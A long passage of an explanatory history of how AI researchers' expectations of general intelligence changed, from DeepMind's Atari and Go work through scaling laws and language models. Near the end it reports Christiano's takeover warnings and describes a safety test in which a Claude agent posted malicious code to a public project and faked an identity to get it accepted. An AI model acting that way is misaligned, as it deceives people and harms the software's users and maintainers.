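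Legg was also early by the standards of other AGI researchers. In a 2009 poll reported in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant saw an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass a Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation. A strong majority expected the critical contribution to come from designs that integrated many components rather than from a narrower technical approach.

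In 2023 Legg gave a somewhat different explanation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said he formed his view around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would reward anyone who found an algorithm that could use more of them. He thought that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

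The 2009 post supports part of this memory, since Legg wrote there that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. He argued at the time that computers would be fast enough and that the brain offered useful hints. But he did not mention the growth of data, the part of his later explanation that best fits today's language models. He may have believed it mattered and left it out.

In the comments under his post, Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". He later told TIME that Hinton and Bengio had both thought his prediction "pretty crazy". This is Legg's recollection, but it fits Bengio's account of his own views at the time.

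### Founding DeepMind

At University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had gone into neuroscience to prepare for work on AI. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis hesitated before saying "AGI" in a talk at the Singularity Summit that August, even though the conference was for people who expected superhuman AI.

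Hassabis proposed to copy the brain's general methods. One of his examples was that the brain seems to replay experiences during sleep and draw general principles from them. He rejected two existing approaches. He thought programmers could not write down all the rules of thought, and he compared copying the brain's physical wiring to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

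DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in a conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), that investors in Britain were "quite confused". According to a review in The Wire of Sebastian Mallaby's recent book about Hassabis, venture capitalists laughed off the ambition. Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the conference, provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

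Thiel was hardly a neutral judge. He had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. His investment in DeepMind shows that he liked the team, but it is weak evidence of how the plan looked to anyone else. By January 2014 DeepMind had results to show, and Google's decision to buy it that month, reportedly for $600 million, is better evidence that outsiders had come to value the work.

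### One design for many games

Legg thought of intelligence as the ability to do well in many different environments, and video games could easily supply many of them. In 2011, when asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was about five years away, he suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it saw and apply its understanding of one game to another. Hassabis liked games because they are self-contained, can be played over and over, and have a clear goal.

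Combining neural networks with reinforcement learning had a poor reputation. The program TD-Gammon had taught itself superhuman backgammon in the early 1990s, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Others showed that the combination could make a network's estimates grow without limit.

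*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the first version of DeepMind's DQN. The network took as input the last four screens it had seen, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Each screen was reduced to 84 × 84 gray pixels. For each possible action, the network estimated Q, the future score.

With no labels to learn from, the program had to construct its own right answer, called the target, from the points it had just won and its estimate of what would follow:

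y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The reward r is the change in score, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program is playing Breakout. It moves the paddle left and the ball breaks a brick, so r = 1. On the next screen, the network's estimates are 2 for moving left, 3 for staying still and 1 for moving right. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the network originally estimated 3.2 for moving left, that estimate was 0.5 too low, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 3.7.

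That target is still mostly a guess, but it is slightly better than the old one because it includes a point the program actually won. Over many games, credit for the point also passes back to earlier moves, so the program can learn that a move was good even if it won no point itself. If no other points are ever scored, the move that wins the point is worth 1, the move before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on.

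Successive screens look nearly alike, and the program's moves determine which screens it sees. If it starts moving mostly left, its training data will soon consist mostly of the left side of the screen. DeepMind therefore stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples of 32, a technique called experience replay. In 2010, Hassabis had described something similar in the sleeping brain. The program also made random moves, all the time at first and later one time in ten, so that it kept trying different moves.

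Hassabis recalled in 2026 that for months the program lost every game of Pong, the simplest game of all, 21–0. He wondered whether his team was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

The 2013 paper covered seven games. In the last column below, 0% is random play and 100% is the play of an expert who had practiced each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN relative to the expert |
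|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues explained that the last three games require a strategy that extends over a long time. They used the same design and settings for all seven games, except that the program chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible to it at the slower rate.

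By February 2015, when *Nature* published a longer paper, DeepMind had tested DQN on 49 Atari games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called DQN the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent". In Breakout it had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind the bricks. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, was most impressed that nobody had told the program about bats, balls or lasers.

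The usual count of 29 successes is a little generous because it includes every game where DQN scored above 75% of the professional's score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of DeepMind's work, Silver (2016), who led the AlphaGo project, said that DQN reached human level in almost half of the games. DQN scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration to do well. Later agents kept failing at that game and three others until DeepMind (2020) announced one that beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the collection.

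"General purpose" fairly described DeepMind's learning procedure but not its networks, since DeepMind trained a separate one for each game. Legg's 2011 milestone called for both playing a wide range of games and transferring understanding between them, and DeepMind had achieved only the first. By 2016 researchers were training one network on several games, but this was only a start, because it is easier than getting a network to use one game to understand another.

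### AlphaGo

Hassabis and Silver had talked about a Go program since they were students at Cambridge in the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten world chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of moves and scoring the positions with rules that people had written. This approach never worked in Go, where all the stones are worth the same and strong players rely on patterns and intuition.

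AlphaGo's policy network supplied some of that intuition by giving each move a probability of being worth considering, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network on games between strong human players, then had the program improve by playing against itself.

The search program ran many simulated continuations using both networks, and at each position in a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

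average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the search tries the move.

In this example, c = 1, N = 100, and results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy network gives an obvious move a probability of 0.5. The search has tried it 79 times, with an average result of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10 / 80, or about 0.16. A strange move has a probability of only 0.05, but its average result over four tries is 0.15. Its total is 0.15 + 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.25, so the search tries the strange move next. If the good results continue, AlphaGo may end up playing it.

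AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Hodson, experts had not expected this for another decade. Legg explained that the program had identified Move 37, the most famous move of the match with Lee, as unlikely but plausible, and that the search then found it was very good.

Supporters thought the result mattered beyond Go. Hassabis said in 2026 that reaching world-champion level had been almost "an aside", because he wanted a method that might work in other fields. When the team got back from Seoul, it began AlphaFold, which later predicted the shapes of proteins. Legg thinks the match changed some people's minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has since written that his views on AI risk changed partly because a program could beat everyone at Go without training on human games.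 A successor to AlphaGo did this in 2017.

Within days of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, LeCun wrote a Facebook post rejecting a commenter's claim that "true AI" needed no more big breakthroughs. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry, and said nobody knew how to make the cake.

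Go also suited AlphaGo unusually well, because both players see the whole board, the rules specify exactly what each move does, and the winner is clear at the end. A program can therefore simulate millions of games perfectly, which it can't do with a conversation or a business decision. Hassabis had been more impressed by Kasparov than by Deep Blue, because Kasparov could also speak five languages and drive a car. AlphaGo had the same limitation compared with Lee Sedol, since it could not play even a simple game like Pong.

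The Go match was strong evidence that machines could learn a kind of judgment people had thought too subtle for them. It was weaker evidence about general intelligence, because it showed success on one more hard task with methods that still needed a simulator and a score.

### Schmidhuber and OpenAI

Schmidhuber had held the ambition longer than anyone at DeepMind. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in early 2015, he said, as he had for years, that his goal since the age of about 15 had been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. In 2003 he had described a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody has built a practical one because such useful proofs are extremely hard to find.

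Schmidhuber's influence on the believers was more practical. Two of the seven people who wrote the 2013 Atari paper, Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, had been his doctoral students, and Legg wrote his thesis in Lugano under Marcus Hutter. Not everyone who trained neural networks shared the skepticism that Krueger found in Montreal, since a student in Lugano could work on handwriting recognition under a professor who talked openly about superhuman machines.

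OpenAI, the other organization set up to pursue general intelligence, began as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. According to Fortune, Google's purchase of DeepMind had helped bring together two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman. Sutskever, who already believed that a large network could do anything a person does in a fraction of a second, became research director. Karpathy, who had called the goal "very, very far" away three years earlier, was also a founding member.

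The announcement was more cautious than its reputation. OpenAI's founders wrote that they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without having to earn a financial return. They described existing systems as impressive but narrow, and gave no date for human-level AI because the history of the field made one so hard to predict. They argued that a leading laboratory should be ready to put the public's interest first whenever human-level AI arrived, and someone who thought general intelligence was 50 years away could have agreed.

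Other researchers were divided. Bengio agreed to advise OpenAI. Bostrom questioned its plan to publish everything, because openness could intensify competition between laboratories and leave them less time for safety. Altman told Lex Fridman in 2023 that many people had thought the founders were crazy to talk about AGI, and that a well-known scientist at a large company's laboratory had sent reporters messages ridiculing them. He did not name the scientist, and his account may be colored by hindsight, since successful founders tend to enjoy recalling early ridicule.

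### Were games the right route?

Reinforcement learning on games became fashionable after DQN, and OpenAI also took it up. In 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that this was "a misstep". He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and had wanted a program more like an accountant, one that could do useful work in the real digital world. At OpenAI he therefore worked on a program that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

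That failed too, and his explanation also applies to Montezuma's Revenge. A program that starts from nothing can learn only from rewards it happens to find. If a web form takes ten correct clicks and there are 100 places to click each time, random clicking will complete the form about once in 100^10, or 10^20, attempts, and until then the program has nothing to learn from. Karpathy now thinks a network has to acquire a good representation of the world before developers train it to act. The programs that operate computers today are built in this order, and their networks acquire that representation by learning to predict text.

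He reached this verdict in hindsight, and it applies partly to himself. Games were a reasonable bet in 2015. Nobody had a language model worth building on, whereas DQN worked, and it learned from pixels without labels when labels were the main bottleneck. But the first networks that could do many different tasks had learned from text rather than games.

Legg's theoretical work had pointed toward prediction. He had studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, which starts with a perfect predictor of sequences and adds search and rewards. In 2023 he said that anyone with a fantastically good predictor had already solved much of the problem. When he made his 2009 forecast, he similarly thought that science already had a fair grasp of how the brain learns from rewards, and that the hard part was a model that could do what the cortex does. DeepMind's famous results of 2013 to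 2016 came mostly from learning from rewards, the part he considered better understood.

LeCun argued against the believers, but he described the missing part at least as well as they did. Networks that learn to predict text need no labels, which makes them a fairly close match for the unsupervised learning that made up most of the cake in his analogy. He and Legg disagreed less about what was missing than about how hard it would be to find. LeCun took the lack of a recipe as a reason to expect a long wait, while Legg expected somebody to find one within about ten years.

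Those who expected this work to lead to general intelligence were right that a general learning procedure, given enough computing power, could go much further than the narrow systems of the time suggested. Their specific reasons have held up less well. Neuroscience contributed little to language models, and skill at Atari games did not lead to skill at anything else. Reinforcement learning later became important again, but as a way to improve networks already trained on a great deal of human writing.

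## What changed researchers' minds, and whose minds did not change?

In the October 2025 interview in which he called the Atari games a misstep, Karpathy told Patel that the field had passed through three phases since he joined it. After AlexNet, everyone began training neural networks, but each network did one task, such as labeling images or translating text. From about 2013, researchers tried to build agents, programs that act in an environment as well as perceive it. Then they turned to large language models.

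Bengio, Hinton and several others changed their minds about general intelligence during the last of these phases, in response to a single network that could do many tasks.

### One model for many tasks

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If training raises p from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

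Predicting the next word is one task, but doing it well takes many abilities. Predicting the word after "The capital of Sweden is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the number after "17 + 25 =" is much easier for a model that can add. Graves had trained a network to predict text in 2013, but the pages it generated made no sense. Later models were trained on the same task, but they had far more weights and a new design, and they were trained on far more text.

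That design was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A Transformer uses attention: at each position in a text, it computes how relevant every earlier position is and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. An LSTM has to process a text in order, but during training a GPU can compute attention for all the positions at once, which made much larger models practical.

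In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. They trained it only to predict text, then tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. To get a translation, they wrote a prompt that listed a few English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ended with an English word alone. The most likely continuation was the French for that word. If the prompt contained questions and answers instead, the same network answered questions.

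The results were uneven. GPT-3 answered 64% of one set of trivia questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71% with several dozen. With examples, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but got about 80% of three-digit sums right and fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. But when the team defined an invented word, GPT-3 used it in a sensible sentence. Two years earlier, Marcus had written that networks had no mechanism for learning from a definition.

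Researchers call this ability in-context learning, because the model learns the task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Patel gave Karpathy a calculation that may help explain it. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the version with 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. While processing a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. He suspects that the layers may carry out something like a small gradient descent as the model processes the prompt, but said nobody knows.

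### What more data and computing power buy

GPT-3 was expensive, and OpenAI had evidence in advance that a larger model would be better. The evidence came from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a network's error falls as its developers add data, weights or computation.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. In every case, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

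error ≈ a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants. The exponent b lay between about 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. A better network design lowered a but hardly changed b. Baidu had earlier estimated that Deep Speech 2's error fell by 40% for every tenfold increase in data. That estimate fits the same formula with b at 0.22, since 10^(−0.22) is about 0.6.

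Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues did the same for Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If the model is large enough, they found, the loss depends on the amount of data D as

L = (D_c / D)^0.095

where D_c is a constant. Doubling D multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or 0.936, so it cuts the loss by about 6%. They found similar laws for the number of weights and for computation, provided that nothing else was in short supply.

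| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss when doubled | Fall in loss when increased tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Weights | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Computation | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

These returns are poor, since halving the loss through data alone would take about 1,500 times as much text. But they are steady, so a laboratory could train a few small models, draw a line through the results and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. GPT-3's loss was close to the line extrapolated from smaller models.

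The scaling laws predict a model's loss but not which abilities come with it. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit addition problems right, while the full model got them all. A researcher could therefore accept the scaling laws in 2020 and still doubt that a lower loss would ever amount to reasoning.

The laws were also wrong about how to divide computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that with ten times as much computation, developers should make a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind checked this by training more than 400 models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that the number of weights and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2 times. They attributed the difference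 partly to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted the step size of gradient descent to the length of each training run. DeepMind then built Chinchilla, which used about as much computation as its earlier model Gopher but divided it differently between weights and text.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
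| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test with a quarter of the weights. This suggested that developers had been training the largest models on too little text.

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have grown about 740 million-fold in the 14 years after AlexNet. The highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

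Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, does not credit scale alone for progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research. According to a forum discussion begun by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the 10^26 figure covers all stages of training. One participant noted that the claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

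*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) divides the gains between better text and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations. Newer text reduced the computation needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12. Newer recipes, which included changes to the network's design and to gradient descent, reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest models used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and the split could be different at full size.

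Both findings qualify what the critics of 2012 to 2018 said. Marcus was right that progress would not come from scale alone. But the improvements in Patel and Han's experiment came from better-chosen text and many adjustments to a familiar kind of network, which are very different from the techniques he had called for.

### Bengio and Hinton

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model it had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Bengio recalled in his 2023 essay that his immediate reaction was to look for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still far from the deliberate reasoning that he, like psychologists, calls system 2. He had been trying to bring such abilities into deep learning for almost a decade.

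Within a month or two he was more impressed. He thought ChatGPT had mostly mastered language and was close to passing the Turing test, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. Yet he thought OpenAI had probably made no fundamental change to the design and had mainly used more computing power and trained for longer or on more or better data. This counted against several published arguments, including some in his own papers, that reasoning required something that existing designs lacked.

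Bengio had previously put human-level AI decades to centuries away. He now put it 5 to 20 years away, between 2028 and 2043, with 90% confidence. He also based this estimate partly on his own unproven work, which nobody else could check. For more than two years, he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might close the gap in reasoning. He did not explain how much weight he gave each reason. His 90% confidence was high, given that he had just found his previous estimate to be badly wrong.

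Hinton changed his estimate in the same months. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. In May, when he left Google, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer. He then wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His two accounts of his earlier view, given about five weeks apart, differ slightly. In a *New Yorker* article from November 2015, he said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, then 55 years away. His later recollections were roughly right but made him sound a little less doubtful than he had been.

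For decades, Geoffrey Hinton had assumed that the brain learned better than backpropagation did, and that making networks more like brains would improve them. Language models, more than any one test, made him doubt this. They had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but far more general knowledge, so he thought backpropagation might be the better learning method.

Copies of a digital network can also share what they learn by training on different texts and then combining the changes to their weights, while people have to explain things to one another. Hinton made this argument in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, and Bengio took it up, adding a figure for human speech of 39 bits a second. At that rate, passing on one full set of changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years, whereas computers do it routinely during training.

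The comparison makes the machines look somewhat better than they are, because a sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject. It also concerns what would follow once machines learned as people do. Bengio treated the question of when that would happen as separate. He thought that if a machine ran on the principles of human intelligence, its hardware would make it superhuman more or less automatically.

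### Hofstadter and Huszár

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, was never part of the deep-learning community, but many of its members had read his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when they were young. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post with excerpts from a June 2023 interview, he had energetically criticized GPT-3 and its predecessor, and people often cited him as an authority against deep learning.

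Hofstadter told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter* that he used to expect hundreds of years to pass before anything even remotely like a human mind appeared. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and AI had seemed to him the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. Now part of him thought machines would eclipse people in five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He listed the developments that had gradually weakened his confidence: Deep Blue's victory at chess, the Go programs, better translation, and later systems that answered difficult questions and wrote poetry.

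He also drew on a program he had written in the 1960s, which produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. He decided that its words meant nothing because they did not correspond to anything in the world, and that symbols acquire meaning when their use matches real things consistently over a long time. ChatGPT mostly met this standard, though it could still make bad mistakes, and he had seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. He still felt bound to grant that its words had some meaning, and from there that it had ideas, did some thinking and had some degree of consciousness.

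A critic can dispute any of these steps, especially the last. Still, Hofstadter set out the standard decades before ChatGPT existed, so he did not invent it to suit the new evidence. He accepted the result although it distressed him.

He was most surprised that the signals in a language model travel in only one direction, from the first layer to the last. His books had connected thought with loops, and he would not have expected deep thinking from a network without them. Several commenters on the forum post replied that a language model does have a loop, because it adds each word it produces to its input and then runs through all its layers again. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a reply of 100 tokens can involve 9,600 steps in sequence, far more than the ten in Sutskever's argument about quick perception. These additional steps are one reason a model that writes out its reasoning can solve problems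 it gets wrong when it answers at once.

Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked in 2023, because his fear came at least nine years before his new forecast. In May 2014, he told about 20 engineers at a Google meeting that he was "terrified", according to a 2019 book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student. He also admitted that he had been "dead wrong" to predict in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But he still doubted that superhuman machines were near.

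In a 2016 blog post titled *Deep Learning Is Easy – Learn Something Harder*, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, advised newcomers to put their effort into more difficult subjects. He revisited the post in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he wrote that he had underestimated how much simple techniques would achieve. He was also now wary of theoretical arguments that a program trained to predict words could never reason, because theory had been a poor guide when it suggested that huge networks would overfit. To change his mind, he only had to accept that his reasons for dismissing language models resembled reasons that had already failed, not that the models were close to general intelligence.

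### Those who kept or revised their doubts

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Hinton, and has disagreed with both since 2023. He has long expected machines to reach human level eventually, but he rejects the idea that language models will get there. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that would learn a model of the world, largely from video, and plan by predicting the results of its actions. It would predict an abstract description of the next moment and leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

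In a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun compared the data available to a child and to a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. The largest language models at the time were trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, around a fiftieth as much. He concluded that language models could not learn from text alone what a child learns by looking. His arithmetic is right, but most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent, so a large part of those 10^15 bytes can't be necessary.

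He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1% and n at 500, that probability is below 1%. The formula holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Patel told Karpathy that models seemed most intelligent to him when they noticed an error and backed up.

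In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun had underestimated how much a network could learn about the physical world from writing. This doesn't refute his general position, since a robot needs a much finer grasp of physics than a chatbot needs to answer a question. He still holds that position, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, formerly Facebook, to found a company that would build systems with world models.

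Marcus repeated his warning in a March 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. His main complaints are still that language models make things up and fail on problems unlike those in their training text. In 2025 he argued that the field was quietly coming around to his view, because the best systems now wrote and ran code, and a code interpreter follows explicit rules in the way he had recommended. He has a point, since such systems are hybrids, but they give the network a larger role than the hybrid he had in mind in 2018. The network writes the program and controls when it runs, and it learned to do both by gradient descent.

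Chollet did revise his view. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a test called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorized knowledge is of little use because the puzzles are new. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later a much stronger model, GPT-4o, scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation.

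Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was still not AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time left until AGI. Like Malik with object detection, he had named his test before anyone passed it and changed his mind when somebody did. He and his colleagues have since made harder versions of ARC. He had never said that solving ARC would prove general intelligence, so he has an answer to any critic who calls this moving the goalposts.

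Karpathy's position is harder to classify. His October 2025 estimate of about a decade is much more optimistic than the "very, very far" of 2012, but he gave it to temper the enthusiasm of people who had called 2025 the year of agents. He wanted an agent to work like an employee or an intern, and said current ones couldn't because they were not intelligent enough, used computers poorly and did not remember what people told them.

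Karpathy also thinks that language models are a different kind of intelligence from animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built in the ability. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet, and he calls the results "ghosts". Training on text gives networks both knowledge and the ability to solve problems, and he suspects that they now rely too much on the knowledge. He would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core". He has also observed that agents do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. This is close to Marcus's old complaint that networks do poorly beyond their training data, but Karpathy thinks researchers can solve the problem.

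Some of Karpathy's list soon became outdated. In February 2026, four months after the interview, he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since.

Mitchell heard the same worries from Hofstadter for years without coming to share them. At the 2014 meeting, several Google researchers predicted human-level AI within 30 years, and she left thinking it would take more than a century. She later wrote that listening to people she respected had made her examine that view. In 2022 she still thought human-level intelligence would be much harder to reach than others expected. The next year, she argued in *Science* that impressive test scores can mislead because the answers may be in the training text or a model may have found a shortcut. Her caution about tests was sound, as the experiment with the invented "Champ Bowl" had shown. It is a reason to test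 models on new problems, but it doesn't imply that they will fail.

### Capability and danger

Some of the researchers above changed their minds about how soon machines will match people or about whether that would be dangerous, but not both. The others changed their minds about both, but at different times.

Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of superhuman machines, and understood its argument about the danger. He still believed that AI research was on a good course, because he thought the problem belonged to a distant future. In early 2023 he decided that this future was closer than he had thought, and the argument became urgent to him. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

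Part of Bengio's worry did not depend on human-level AI. Anyone could turn an apparently harmless language model to malicious ends with a little extra training, at almost no cost. AutoGPT, which ran a chatbot in a loop so that it could pursue goals on the internet, showed how easily people could turn a chatbot into an agent. Bengio also suspected that he had avoided the subject because it was painful to think that his life's work might do harm. He acknowledged that his new opinions might be biased too, and asked people on both sides to examine why they were certain.

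Marcus separated the danger of AI from its progress toward general intelligence. He signed the same letter and testified to the US Senate in May 2023 in favor of regulation, while continuing to argue that language models were nowhere near general intelligence. He titled a post that March *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He thought unreliable systems used by hundreds of millions of people could do a lot of damage, partly because they were not intelligent enough. LeCun shares none of this alarm. He told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and he believes that engineers can make machines safe as they work out how to build them, which is close to what Ng said about Mars in 2015.

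According to Mitchell, Hofstadter was afraid in 2014 that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce, so that a few simple methods could account for what he valued most in humanity. Machines harming people was not his main worry then, but by 2023 he also thought it conceivable that they would destroy us.

In November 2026 Hinton spoke in Toronto at the second annual Hinton Lectures (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he said that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to asking "a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult".

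Hinton was probably not as uniformly hopeful at the time as he remembers. In the 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people, and that he carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". But he was talking there about what governments would do with AI, while the fear he described in Toronto is of what AI might do without anyone's permission.

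The lecturer that week was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. As an example of the behavior that worries him, Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project, then created a false identity to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. Hinton and Christiano both blamed the way developers train such models, which rewards answers that people rate highly whether or not the system is pursuing the goals the developers intended.

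People who build the largest models now use scaling measurements for a purpose nobody had in mind in 2017. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories set limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He noted that the idea has a weakness because loss is measured after a model has learned to predict text, and so does not reflect what the model learns in the reinforcement learning that follows.

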